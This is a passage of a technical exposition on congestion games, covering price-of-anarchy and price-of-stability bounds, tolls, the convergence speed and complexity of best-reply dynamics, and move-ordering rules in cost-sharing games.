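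The same method gives the 4/3 bound for non-atomic games. A driver in a continuum adds nothing to the load, so z + 1 becomes z, and the inequality we need is yz ≤ y² + z²/4, which holds because (y − z/2)² is never negative. This gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the ratio is at most 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. The atomic bound is larger because of the extra user in z + 1. When loads are one or two, that user adds a lot to the cost of switching, which can keep people in a bad state that a continuum of drivers would leave.

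An obvious remedy is to charge drivers for the delay they cause. On a road with cost ax + b and load k, each driver adds *a* to the cost of the k − 1 others, so the toll is a(k − 1). With this toll the potential equals the social cost (excluding tolls, which are only transfers), so every best reply lowers the social cost. In Braess's network, the first driver to consider the link would save 15 minutes but pay 20 more in tolls, and so would stay put. The optimum is always an equilibrium under this toll. But there may be other equilibria, and by Kleer and Schäfer's formula the worst can have 3 times the optimal social cost, compared with 2.5 times without a toll. They also discuss a set of fixed tolls that lowers the price of anarchy to 2.155 but raises the price of stability from 1.577 to 2.013. A toll can therefore improve the worst equilibrium while making the best one worse, or the reverse,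 so the choice of toll depends on which equilibrium drivers are likely to reach.

### Steeper costs

Travel times on real roads usually rise faster than in proportion to traffic. A common formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads uses the fourth power of the load. If Pigou's narrow road takes x⁴ hours instead of x when a share x of the drivers use it, everyone still ends up on it and takes an hour. The optimum puts about 67% of drivers on the narrow road, where the trip takes 12 minutes, and the average trip takes 28 minutes. The average at equilibrium is therefore about 2.15 times the optimal average. Christodoulou and colleagues note that Pigou's network is the worst case for a very broad class of costs, so 2.15 is also the upper limit on this ratio for non-atomic networks with polynomial costs up to the fourth degree.

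As the degree *d* increases, the non-atomic limit grows roughly like d/log d, so selfish routing can be arbitrarily bad. In atomic games the limit grows much faster than this, and faster than exponentially with the degree. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, give it as about 9.6 for quadratic costs. If a road's cost is x^d, a second user multiplies it by 2^d, which makes leaving a bad equilibrium very costly. The best equilibrium is much less sensitive to the degree. According to *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018), the price of stability grows only in proportion to *d* when all users have the same weight.

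### Outcomes that are not equilibria

The proof of the 5/2 bound used the equilibrium condition only once, to establish that no user gains by switching to their strategy in the optimum. The smoothness inequality holds for all states, so the bound also covers users who never reach an equilibrium.

Suppose drivers play the game every day and use no-regret learning. Over time, each driver's average cost is then at most a tiny amount above what it would have been if they had taken their optimal-state route every day. Adding this up over all drivers and applying the smoothness inequality to each day shows that the average social cost is at most 5/3 of the optimum plus 1/3 of itself, apart from an error that vanishes over time. So the long-run average is at most 5/2 of the optimum even if the drivers keep changing routes forever, although the cost on a single day can be higher.

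Roughgarden shows that every smoothness bound extends in this way, with no loss, to several kinds of outcome:

- mixed equilibria, where users choose at random and independently;
- correlated equilibria, where a shared signal recommends a strategy to each user and nobody gains by ignoring it;
- the long-run average of no-regret learning.

For congestion games, he also proves that the method always gives the exact worst-case ratio for a given class of cost functions, so no bound for pure equilibria alone can be better. Under further conditions, smoothness also limits the cost of best-reply sequences that have not yet reached an equilibrium. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) extends such bounds to users who don't know each other's preferences, provided those preferences are statistically independent.

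The limit is higher for approximate equilibria, in which no user can cut their cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε. For affine atomic games, Christodoulou and colleagues put it at 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) for ε up to 1/3, which is about 2.9 when ε = 0.1. Ignoring small gains makes the worst case worse, but it can also keep users at a good state. In Braess's network, the first driver to take the link could cut a 65-minute trip to 50 minutes, a factor of 1.3. If drivers didn't switch for gains of that size, nobody would use the link and the optimum would last.

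Because the guarantee is so broad, it rules out rather little. Piliouras and colleagues consider *N* users and two identical roads, where each user's cost is the number of users on their road. If everyone takes the same road, the social cost is N², compared with N²/2 for an even split. The ratio is 2, which is within the bound of 5/2. With ten users, each has a cost of 10 and could reduce it to 1 by switching, so users making best replies would leave this state at once. Even choosing a road by tossing a coin would give a user an expected cost of at most 5.5, whatever the other nine did. A social cost within the 5/2 bound is therefore poor evidence that users are behaving sensibly.

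### Costs with a negative intercept

Piliouras and colleagues also object to the assumption that the constant b in ax + b is never negative. A road with a load of zero has no users, so they see no reason why the cost formula should give a sensible value there. Their example is a machine that takes one second to run each task and one second to set up between tasks, so k tasks take 2k − 1 seconds. The cost is positive and rising at every load that can occur, even though b is −1. They add that curves fitted to data often have negative coefficients.

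Without the assumption, there is no longer any limit on the price of anarchy. They prove this with a game for two drivers, who each choose between A and B. There are four roads, and every combination of choices makes the drivers share exactly one of them. The two drivers always pay the same amount:

| | Second driver chooses A | Second driver chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver chooses A** | 101 each | 100 each |
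| **First driver chooses B** | 1 each | 101 each |

The state where each driver has a cost of 100 is a strict equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would have a cost of 101. The state where each has a cost of 1 is also a strict equilibrium. The price of anarchy is therefore 100, and we can make it as large as we like by replacing 100 and 101 with larger numbers. Best replies can reach either equilibrium. If both drivers start with A, the first driver's switch to B brings each driver's cost down to 1, but if the second driver moves first, both end up with a cost of 100.

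The mathematics is right, but the result is less damaging to the classical bounds than it may sound. It is also not entirely new, as Kleer and Schäfer had already listed the price of anarchy for such costs as infinite in 2017. More importantly, a cost like 2x − 1 is not enough to produce it. Suppose that on every road, a second user raises the cost by at most ρ times what a lone user pays. For affine costs and ρ of at least 1/2, Kleer and Schäfer's formula then limits the price of anarchy to

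(2ρ² + 2ρ + 1)/(ρ + 1).

With ρ = 1, the limit is the familiar 5/2. For the machine with the set-up time, ρ is 2 and the limit is 13/3, or about 4.3. With ρ = 10, it is about 20. The ratio can grow without limit only if ρ can. In the game above, the shared road in the bad equilibrium might cost 0.4 when one driver uses it and 99.6 when two do.

This also gives a practical meaning to the usual assumption that an affine cost has a non-negative intercept. The assumption holds exactly when the cost to each of two users is at most twice the cost to a lone user. It is therefore a claim about how sharply congestion sets in, which one can check for a given road or machine, although Piliouras and colleagues treat it as an algebraic convention. Where it fails, the formula with the right ρ should replace 5/2.

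The limit on how far best replies can raise the social cost still holds as long as costs are positive for a lone user and never fall with load, because F then lies between zero and C. Play that starts at the optimum can therefore at most double the social cost, even in games where the price of anarchy is very large. Kleer and Schäfer accordingly list a price of stability of 2 for this wider class, although the price of anarchy is infinite.

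A second part of the objection is harder to answer. Adding the same constant to every driver's cost changes nobody's choices but lowers the ratio, and subtracting one raises it. If each of Braess's four drivers has an extra 100 minutes of motorway before S, the price of anarchy drops from 1.23 to 720/660, or 1.09, though the link still wastes an hour of their time in total. Piliouras and colleagues show that averaging over starting states doesn't fix this. In a version of their game where the two equilibria cost 1 and 2 each, they calculate that the replicator dynamics leads to the worse one from 26% of starting states, for an average ratio of 1.26. If we subtract almost 1 from every cost, the same 26% still lead to the worse equilibrium, but the better one costs almost nothing, so the average ratio grows without limit as the amount subtracted approaches 1.

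Travel time has a natural zero, so a ratio of travel times is meaningful if we say which part of the trip it covers. A cost fitted to data or measured on an arbitrary scale may have no natural zero. In that case, the difference between the two social costs is a safer measure than their ratio, because adding a constant to every user's cost doesn't change the difference.

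## How many moves does it take?

Best-reply dynamics in a congestion game always stop eventually, but that is of little use if they take too long. We can count the moves until no player wants to switch, or only the moves until the social cost is reasonably low, which can be a much smaller number.

### A limit from the potential

Suppose that costs never fall as load rises, that each driver's trip initially takes at most two hours, and that drivers switch only if they save at least a minute. Rosenthal's potential, Φ, is at most the social cost, so with n drivers it starts at 120n minutes or less. Each switch lowers Φ by at least a minute, and Φ cannot fall below zero. Drivers therefore switch at most 120n times in total, or 120 times each on average. This holds for any network and any order of moves.

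The argument depends on the one-minute threshold. If drivers switch for any gain, a move may lower Φ by only a tiny fraction of its starting value. With 40 resources that cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, Φ can start above a trillion and fall by only 1 per move.

Computer scientists call a number of moves polynomial if it is at most some fixed power of the size of the game, such as the square of the number of users. It is exponential if it multiplies by a fixed factor each time the game grows by a fixed amount, as 2^n doubles each time n grows by one. A polynomial number of moves can be large, but an exponential number soon becomes too large to be practical as the game grows.

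### As hard as any local search

Finding an equilibrium is a local search problem. Such a problem has a finite set of candidate solutions, each with a score and a list of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour. In a congestion game the candidates are the states, the score is Φ, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one user's strategy. The class PLS ("polynomial local search") contains the local search problems in which a computer can quickly score a candidate and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none, though the whole search may take a great many steps.

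*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) proved that finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, so a fast method for finding one would give a fast method for every problem in PLS.

Their simplest proof turns a known hard problem into a congestion game. In the problem, pupils each choose one of two buses, and certain trios quarrel if all three ride together. Each trio has a weight, the cost of a quarrel to each member. The game has two resources for every trio, one per bus. Each resource costs nothing with one or two users, and costs each user the trio's weight with three. A pupil who picks a bus uses that bus's resource for every trio they belong to. Φ is then the total weight of the trios that ride together, and an equilibrium is a division of the pupils in which no pupil can lower Φ by switching buses. Finding such a division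 was already known to be PLS-complete.

The proof also implies that some games have starting states from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long, no matter how the order of moves is chosen. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about what computers can do quickly.

Giving all users the same list of strategies doesn't help either. Fabrikant and colleagues add a private resource to all the strategies on each user's list. This resource has no delay with one user and an enormous delay with two. Every user can then choose from any list, but at an equilibrium exactly one user chooses from each, as in the original game.

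Road networks with a single origin and destination are an exception, at least for a planner who can compute all the routes centrally. The planner replaces each road with n lanes that hold one driver each, where lane k costs what the road would cost at load k. Sending n drivers through at the lowest total lane cost minimises Φ, because drivers fill each road's cheapest lanes first. Standard algorithms solve this problem quickly.

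*On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) shows that drivers who switch one at a time may still need exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium in these networks. A planner could therefore compute and announce an equilibrium long before the drivers found one themselves.

Finding an equilibrium remains hard even if users can choose at random. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023) cites a proof that finding a possibly mixed equilibrium is complete for CLS, a related complexity class, so a fast general method is unlikely.

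### Games that settle quickly

If each user picks a single resource, best replies reach an equilibrium in a polynomial number of moves, however widely the costs vary. With m resources and n users, there are at most nm different values of c_e(k). The proof replaces these costs with their ranks, from lowest to highest, giving equal costs the same rank. A user who picks one resource gains by switching exactly when the new cost has a lower rank, so using ranks doesn't change which moves are improvements. Rosenthal's sum, calculated with ranks, adds up n numbers that are each at most nm. It starts at n²m or less and falls by at least 1 with every move, so there are at most n²m moves.

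Take six jobs that all start on a slow machine, where each takes a million minutes times the number of jobs there. On the fast machine, each takes one minute times the number of jobs. Φ starts at 21 million, which would allow 21 million moves if each saved one minute. The 12 possible costs have ranks 1 to 12, so the sum of ranks starts at 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 = 57. It cannot fall below 21, so there are at most 36 moves. (In fact each job moves once, and play stops after six.)

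Ranks don't work for routes in general, because a route's cost is the sum of its roads' costs. Suppose a driver switches from two roads that cost 1 and 100 to two that cost 5 and 6. The driver saves 90, but if these are the only costs in the game, the ranks add up to 5 both before and after the switch.

Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking found that the method extends as far as games in which each user's strategies are the bases of a matroid. In these games, all of a user's strategies contain the same number of resources, and the user can get from any strategy to any other by exchanging one resource at a time, with an allowed strategy at every step. Examples include choosing any three of ten servers, and choosing cables that connect a set of offices without forming a loop.

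With a matroid, we can pair each resource that a best reply drops with one that it adds, so that the added resource never costs more than the dropped one. At least one of these swaps must lower the cost, so the sum of ranks falls with every move. If each strategy contains r resources, the sum starts at no more than n²mr, so there are at most n²mr moves. The argument needs best replies because a user who makes any improving move might swap resources costing 1 and 100 for ones costing 5 and 6, when keeping the resource that costs 1 would have been better still.

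Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking also proved that the matroid property is necessary for the guarantee if it is based only on the structure of each user's list of strategies. A guarantee can also be based on how different users' strategies fit together, and some road networks settle even faster for this reason.

Fotakis (2008), in *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths*, studied extension-parallel networks. Such a network is a single road, a smaller extension-parallel network with one road added at its beginning or end, or two extension-parallel networks joined side by side at the same endpoints. If all n drivers have the same origin and destination and costs never fall as load rises, each driver makes at most one best reply, so play stops within n moves. This is because a driver who is already on a best route is still on one after someone else makes a best reply. The limit is the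 lowest possible, since in some of these games every driver has to move.

In some networks, drivers choose one of two roads to a river and then one of two bridges across it. Such a network is not extension-parallel, because neither stage is a single road. But choosing one road and one bridge is a matroid game, so best-reply dynamics still converge in polynomial time.

Even identical users with one resource each may need more than one move apiece if costs first fall and then rise with load. *Convergence of best-response dynamics in games with conflicting congestion effects* (Feldman and Tamir, 2015) considers jobs that each choose a machine, where a job's cost is the machine's load plus an equal share of a fixed charge. In one example there are 250 jobs and five machines, each with a fixed charge of 100, and 246 of the jobs start on one machine. The cost per job on a machine falls with each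 arrival until there are ten jobs, then rises. Jobs fill the second machine, then some of them leave it for the third, and so on. Play takes 312 moves to reach 50 jobs per machine. If a job with the highest cost always moves first, the number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of jobs.

### Stopping at an approximate equilibrium

People may not bother to switch for a small gain, so we can also ask how long play takes to reach an approximate equilibrium. This was easy to answer with the one-minute threshold, but a percentage threshold is harder to analyse because 10% of a very short trip is almost nothing.

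Chien and Sinclair (2007), in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, proved that play reaches an approximate equilibrium quickly under two conditions. All users must have the same list of strategies, and adding a user to a resource must multiply its cost by at most a fixed factor α. The second condition is mild, since it allows costs that double with every user. But it rules out private resources of the kind that Fabrikant and colleagues used, and without this condition any game could be rewritten as one where all users have the same list.

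Suppose users switch only if they save more than a fraction ε of their cost, and the user with the largest percentage gain always moves first. Because Φ is at most the social cost, the user with the highest cost pays at least Φ/n. If that user moves, Φ falls by more than a fraction ε/n. If somebody else moves, the high-cost user could have copied the switch and paid at most α times the mover's new cost. Since the high-cost user's percentage gain would have been no larger than the mover's, the mover's old cost must have been at least 1/α of the highest. So every move lowers Φ by at least a fraction ε/(αn), and with whole-number costs of at most C, play stops after about

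(nα/ε) · log(nC) moves.

For 100 users, costs up to 1,000, α = 2 and a 10% threshold, the limit is about 23,000 moves. Raising the highest cost to a million raises the limit only to about 37,000.

Chien and Sinclair prove a similar limit for any order of moves in which everyone gets regular chances to switch. They also let users have different thresholds. A user who moves only for a 20% gain will rarely want to move, even if others keep switching for gains of 1%.

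The proof fails when users have different lists, because a driver with a long trip can't copy someone who lives elsewhere. A driver with a very short trip may then repeatedly make large percentage savings that hardly change Φ. In *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, Skopalik and Vöcking (2008) constructed games where every sequence of such moves from certain states to an approximate equilibrium is exponentially long, even though an extra user multiplies costs by at most a fixed factor. They also proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete in general, for any constant approximation factor.

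These results do not rule out fast methods for particular kinds of cost. For linear costs, *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a state where no user can cut their cost by much more than half.

### When the social cost is already low

A planner may not mind if drivers keep switching routes, as long as their trips are short on average. With affine costs, even an equilibrium can have up to 5/2 times the optimal social cost, so a planner might reasonably ask how soon best replies bring the social cost within some constant factor of the optimum.

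Christodoulou, Mirrokni and Sidiropoulos proved that after one round, in which each user moves once, the ratio of the cost to the optimal cost can still be proportional to the number of users. They also proved that no fixed number of rounds is guaranteed to keep the ratio below a constant for any number of users.

However, the ratio of the total cost to the optimum is at most proportional to n. We can reduce every affine game to one where each road's cost equals its load. When a user moves, they could choose their strategy from the optimum, and each road in it would cost them at most n. Their best reply therefore costs at most n times the number of roads in that strategy. Each of those roads costs at least 1 in the optimum, so the users' costs just after moving add up to at most n times the optimal total. Later arrivals make the roads more crowded, but this at most doubles the total.

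In each of the next rounds, the ratio of the social cost to the optimal cost falls to roughly its square root. Suppose the ratio is x when a round begins. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the users' strategies in the optimal solution, evaluated at the current loads, have a total cost of at most √x times the optimal cost. When their turn comes, each user can switch to their strategy in that solution for roughly its cost at those loads, plus the cost of any crowding that earlier movers have added.

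Fanelli, Moscardelli and Skopalik (2011), in *On the Impact of Fair Best Response Dynamics*, give an inequality that limits the ratio after each round. With 65,536 users who each move once per round, the ratio is at most about 131,000 after one round, 1,458 after two, 163 after three, 61 after four and 41 after five. Because the calculation involves repeated square roots, the number of rounds needed grows like log log n, which is only 5 for four billion users (with logarithms to base 2). Fanelli, Flammini and Moscardelli (2012), in *The speed of convergence in congestion games under best-response dynamics*, proved that about n log log n best replies are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary to reach a constant factor, even when each user picks a single resource.

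The constant in this example is large, and repeating the calculation forever lowers the bound only to about 33, far above the 5/2 that holds at equilibrium. The method shows that the ratio stops depending on the number of users, but it doesn't show that drivers are doing well after five rounds.

The result also requires that everyone moves regularly. A driver who never gets a turn could be stuck on a terrible route, but giving everyone an occasional turn is not enough. In *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues (2008) constructed a game with linear costs in which everyone gets a turn in every round, yet the social cost is about √n/log n times the optimum even after exponentially many best replies.

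Their game contains a binary counter, a group of users whose best replies count down from a large number to zero. Each of these users has an alternative whose cost would be about √n times lower if nobody else were on it. About √n other users move from one alternative to the next, always occupying the one that belongs to the user whose turn it is. Each counter user's alternative is therefore empty most of the time but crowded at the one moment when that user could take it.

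To block everyone in this way, a few users must move many times while the others move once. Fanelli and colleagues measure this imbalance by β, the largest number of times that anyone moves in a round. They prove that after about log log n rounds, the social cost is at most a constant times β times the optimum. They also show that it can stay almost this high for exponentially long. Imbalance does not have this effect if all users have the same list of strategies. Awerbuch and colleagues also report a result by Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta that best replies in random order bring the social cost within a constant factor of the optimum in polynomial expected time, so nobody has to enforce a fixed order of moves.

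Ignoring small gains is another way to prevent this kind of blocking. Let Δ be the total of what each user could save by switching alone from the current state. The smoothness inequality for affine costs gives

C(s) ≤ (5/2) · C(s\*) + (3/2) · Δ,

where *s*\* is the optimum. So if the social cost is well above 5/2 times the optimum, users must have large savings available. When it is more than 5 times the optimum, for example, Δ is at least a third of the social cost, and some user can save at least Φ/(3n). If the user with the largest saving always moves, 100 users who start with Φ at 1,000 times its minimum bring the ratio down to 5 within about 2,100 moves.

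Awerbuch and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't require choosing the user with the largest saving at each step. Users move only if they can cut their cost by at least a small fixed percentage, and everyone gets a chance to move at least once in every T moves. The social cost then gets as close as we like to 5/2 times the optimum in a polynomial number of moves. It may rise later, but only by a constant factor.

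This does not contradict Skopalik and Vöcking, because users with tiny costs may still keep switching for an exponentially long time. With affine costs, the delay a user can cause someone else is at most proportional to the user's own cost. A user who seriously blocks others must therefore have a substantial cost, and a percentage cut in that cost lowers Φ substantially, so the blocking cannot last.

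When no driver can save a minute by switching, Δ is less than n minutes. With affine costs, the average trip then takes at most a minute and a half more than 5/2 times the optimal average. Under the one-minute threshold, drivers reach this state after at most 120 switches each on average.

### Do slow games make equilibrium a poor prediction?

Feldman and Tamir argue that an equilibrium is a more plausible prediction if natural behaviour leads to one within a few moves. Papadimitriou presents the difficulty of computing a mixed equilibrium in general games as evidence that players may take prohibitively long to reach one.

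PLS-completeness raises doubts about other ways of reaching equilibrium as well as best replies. If any learning or bargaining process quickly reached an equilibrium in every congestion game, a computer could simulate it and quickly solve every problem in PLS. So unless PLS is much easier than it appears, no realistic process finds an exact equilibrium quickly in all congestion games.

But this is a claim about *all* congestion games, and the known slow ones are peculiar. In Awerbuch and colleagues' counter, the costs include terms that grow by a factor of at least 200n(n + 1) with each binary digit, where n is the number of digits. With ten digits, the largest of these terms is more than 10³⁹ times the smallest, even though the counter starts at only 1,023. No road network has travel times that vary this much. Commuters also have little reason to switch routes to save a few seconds, and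 if they switch only when they save at least a fixed number of minutes, play can't be exponentially long. The slow games are therefore a weak reason to doubt that commuters get close to an equilibrium, although commuters may never reach an exact one.

In *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*, Giannakopoulos (2023) uses smoothed analysis to make precise the idea that bad cases are fragile. Spielman and Teng introduced this method to explain why a standard algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time in the worst case. An adversary chooses the game, random noise then changes each cost slightly, and we ask how many moves play takes on average over the noise.

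In the basic version, all costs lie between 0 and 1, and each resource's cost at each load has its own independent noise. A parameter φ limits how concentrated the noise can be. At φ = 1 every cost is completely random, and as φ grows the game approaches the adversary's original. If users switch only when switching cuts their cost by a factor of more than 1 + ε, the expected number of moves is at most about φn²m³/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound holds for any starting state and any order of moves, even if users have different sets of strategies.

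This is because each move saves at least about ε times the smallest cost in the game. Play can be exponentially long only if some cost is exponentially small compared with the others, and noise makes this very unlikely. When a cost is that small, the number of possible load patterns still limits the length of play.

This is good evidence that exponentially long play needs carefully tuned costs, but it doesn't prove that play is quick. For 100 users, 50 resources, φ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a limit of about 125 billion moves. Independent noise at each load is also a strange model of a road, where the delay with 50 cars should be close to the delay with 51. Giannakopoulos treats polynomial costs separately, but the limit for them grows even faster with the number of users, like n^(d+1) for costs of degree d. All these limits are for approximate equilibria. For exact ones, Giannakopoulos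 cites a polynomial smoothed result only for a rather restrictive class of games.

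## Do the starting point and the order of moves decide the outcome?

Best replies in a congestion game always end at an equilibrium, but many games have several equilibria, and some cost far more than others. The starting point and the order of moves can determine which one the players reach. With affine costs that rise with load, even the worst equilibrium has at most 5/2 times the optimal social cost. The ratio can be much larger when users split a fixed price, so that each pays less as more of them join.

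### Sharing a fixed price

In a cost-sharing game, the k users of a link with fixed price P split that price equally, so each pays P/k. The earlier example of ten firms renting data links is a game of this kind. The social cost is the total price of all links that have at least one user.

A link's cost to each user still depends only on how many use it, so this is a congestion game and Rosenthal's potential still applies. A link with price P and k users adds

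P + P/2 + … + P/k = P · H_k

to Φ, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k is called the k-th harmonic number. These numbers grow very slowly. H_4 is about 2.08, H_100 is about 5.19, and the millionth is only about 14.4.

Suppose four users each need one of two links, priced 3.9 and 1, and the users of a link split its price equally. If all four are on the expensive link, each pays 0.975. A user who moved alone to the cheap link would pay 1, so this is a strict equilibrium, although its total cost is almost four times the optimum. The only other equilibrium has all four users on the cheap link, paying 0.25 each.

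Now suppose play starts with three users on the expensive link, paying 1.3 each, and one on the cheap link, paying 1. All four would like to switch. If the lone user moves first, their cost falls from 1 to 0.975, and play stops with a social cost of 3.9. If one of the other three moves first, that user's cost falls from 1.3 to 0.5, the remaining two follow, and play stops with a social cost of 1. The lone user saves 0.025 by moving first, but the group ends up paying 2.9 more than if one of the others had moved first. Φ falls from 8.15 to 8.125 in the first case and to about 2.08 in the second.

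The order of moves matters only from this kind of starting point. If at least two users begin on the cheap link, everyone ends up there, no matter who moves first.

### When best replies leave the optimum

Best-reply dynamics can move away from the optimum even when they start there. Suppose four users can share a link priced 1.01, and each also has a private link, priced 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 respectively. The optimum is for all four to share, paying 0.2525 each, but the user with the 1/4 link would pay slightly less by switching to it. After that user leaves, the other three each pay more, and the next one leaves too.

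| Private link of the user who leaves | User's cost | Users still sharing | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 4 | 1.010 |
| 1/4 | 0.2525 to 0.2500 | 3 | 1.260 |
| 1/3 | 0.3367 to 0.3333 | 2 | 1.593 |
| 1/2 | 0.5050 to 0.5000 | 1 | 2.093 |
| 1 | 1.0100 to 1.0000 | 0 | 2.083 |

The social cost ends at 25/12, a little over twice the optimum. The order of moves cannot prevent this, because only one user wants to move at each step. The final state is also the only equilibrium. But each user cuts their own cost by just under 1%, so users would stay at the optimum if they ignored savings that small.

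The example comes from Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, who also proved that it is the worst possible case. Their proof compares the potential with the social cost. A link with price P adds P to the social cost if anyone uses it, and between P and P · H_n to the potential, where n is the number of users in the game. Adding up over all links gives

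C ≤ Φ ≤ H_n · C.

As with affine costs, play that starts at the optimum can only lower Φ, so it ends at an equilibrium that costs at most H_n times the optimum. The price of stability is therefore at most H_n. If n users have private links priced 1, 1/2, …, 1/n and can also use a shared link priced just above 1, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost can be made arbitrarily close to H_n.

The price of anarchy, by contrast, can be as high as n. The first example reaches this ratio when n users choose between links priced n and 1. The ratio cannot exceed n, because at an equilibrium no user pays more than the full price of their route in the optimal network, and that route costs no more than the whole network. For a million users, the best equilibrium therefore costs at most about 14.4 times the optimum, while the worst can cost a million times the optimum.

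This gap gives a planner a good reason to care about the starting point. The same argument shows that play from any state ends at an equilibrium costing at most H_n times as much as that state, so a planner could propose a fairly cheap network and let users adjust from there. Finding the best equilibrium directly is less promising, because Anshelevich and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium below a given cost is NP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist.

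The H_n bound is exact only if links can be one-way. In the network version of the example, all users start at the same place, and free one-way links lead from the end of the shared link to each user's destination. If these free links were two-way, everyone could take the private link priced 1/4 and then the free links to their own destination, for a total price of 1/4. Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli proved in *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design* that the price of stability is at most a constant, however many users there are, if all links are two-way and every location has a user who wants to connect to the same source.

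### Choosing who moves next

A planner who cannot choose the starting state may still be able to decide who may switch next. Feldman, Snappir and Tamir (2017), in *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics*, introduced a way to score rules for making this choice. For each starting state, they divide the social cost of the worst equilibrium reachable under the rule by that of the best equilibrium reachable from the same state through best replies in any order. The rule's inefficiency is the highest such ratio over all starting states. It is 1 for a perfect rule and cannot exceed the price of anarchy.

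The score compares the outcome with the best equilibrium *reachable* from the starting point, not with the optimum, so it does not penalise a rule when no good equilibrium can be reached. If all four users in the first example begin on the link with cost 3.9, nobody will move, so the ratio for that start is 1 under every rule.

One obvious rule is to let the user with the highest cost move first, among those who want to move. It works when three users are on the link priced 3.9 and one is on the link priced 1, because the users paying 1.3 move before the one paying 1. It can fail when there are three links, priced 4, 3.6 and 1, with one user on the first, three on the second and none on the third. The user paying 4 moves first and joins the second link, which costs them 0.9, because the empty link would cost them 1. Nobody then wants to move, and the social cost is 3.6. If one of the three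 users on the second link had moved first, they would have switched to the empty link, lowering their cost from 1.2 to 1. Everyone else would have followed, for a social cost of 1. Feldman and colleagues use a version of this example with n users to show that the rule's inefficiency is n, which equals the price of anarchy.

Under a better rule, called Min-Path, the next mover is the user whose best reply has the lowest total price, counting the full price of each link and not just the user's share. If everyone has the same origin and destination, no other order of moves leads to a cheaper outcome. The first mover's new route becomes more attractive to the others, since one more person shares its price, and all later movers choose it too. The first move therefore settles the outcome, and Min-Path ensures that this move is to the cheapest route that is anyone's best reply.

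Min-Path can fail when users have different destinations. Suppose ten users start at the beginning of a line of ten stages, and user 1 travels one stage, user 2 two, and so on. Each of the first nine stages has one link priced 1.01 and another priced 9 in the first stage, 8 in the second, and so on down to 1. The tenth stage has only a link priced 1.01. At the start, each user takes the 1.01 link in the last stage of their trip and the other link in every earlier stage. In each of the first nine stages, users on each link would gain by switching to the other, and whoever moves first decides which link everyone ends up on.

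It is best to let user 10 move first. That user switches to the cheap link in every stage, everyone else follows, and the social cost is 10.1. Min-Path instead lets user 1 move first, because user 1's best reply is a single link that costs 9, while user 10's new route costs 10.1 in total. User 1's move commits everyone to the expensive link in the first stage. The same happens in each later stage, and the social cost ends up at about 46. The rule gives priority to users with short trips, even when they choose links that are expensive for the distance covered.

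When all users share an origin, Min-Path's inefficiency can grow in proportion to the number of stages. If their origins also differ, it can double with each extra stage. When all users on such a line share an origin, a planner who knows the whole game can do better by using Feldman and colleagues' fast method for computing the best order of moves.

### Rules that use limited information

Both rules so far are *local*. They rank users by a short description of each one's situation, and the ranking of two descriptions does not depend on who else is in the game. In cost-sharing games, the description contains a user's current cost, the total price of their current route, and the same two numbers for their best reply. A local rule would be convenient because the planner would not need to study the whole network.

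Feldman and colleagues proved that no local rule works well in general, even on the extension-parallel networks where best replies settle so quickly when costs rise with load. Their proof uses two games that contain the same two descriptions:

| | Current cost | Price of current route | Cost after best reply | Price of new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 22 | 34 | 10 | 30 |
| User B | 15 | 30 | 13 | 34 |

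In the first game, with 100 users, play ends at a social cost of about 764 if A moves first and 34 if B does. In the second, it ends at 30 if A moves first and 658 if B does. Any local rule that ranks one above the other therefore does badly in one of the two games. The games differ in what the other 96 users will do afterwards, and neither A's description nor B's includes that information.

Even with full knowledge of the game, finding an order of moves that guarantees an inefficiency below the order of n is NP-hard in general networks. The proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of numbers that add up to 2 into two groups that each add up to 1. Each number is the price of a link that some user is about to take. A good equilibrium is reachable only if users whose link prices add up to 1 move before two key users do. If the total is too low, the first key user stays put, and if it is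 too high, the second takes the wrong route.

Min-Path's success with equal weights is rather fragile. If each user's cost on a link is proportional to their weight, its inefficiency can be of order n even when the weights are almost equal, everyone has the same origin and destination, and there are only two stages.

Feldman and colleagues also studied job scheduling, with the social cost defined as the highest cost of any job. If jobs of different lengths choose among m identical machines, and each job's cost is the total length of the jobs on its machine, no local rule has an inefficiency below the price of anarchy, 2m/(m + 1). The harm is limited, though, because this ratio is always below 2. With two machines it is 4/3, so even the worst order leads to a social cost at most a third above the optimum.

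The order matters more if each machine also has a fixed charge that its jobs share. Suppose the charge is 1,000 and all jobs have length 1, so that each job on a machine with load k has cost k + 1000/k, which is lowest at a load of about 32. Ten machines start with 10 jobs each, and an eleventh starts with 1,000. If jobs on the crowded machine move first, they spread out until every machine has 100 jobs, at a cost of 110 per job. But jobs on the other ten machines can also lower their cost by moving to a slightly fuller machine. If they move first, nine of those machines can empty into the tenth. Jobs on the crowded machine then move only to the tenth, and play ends with 550 jobs on each of the two machines, at a cost of about 552 per job.

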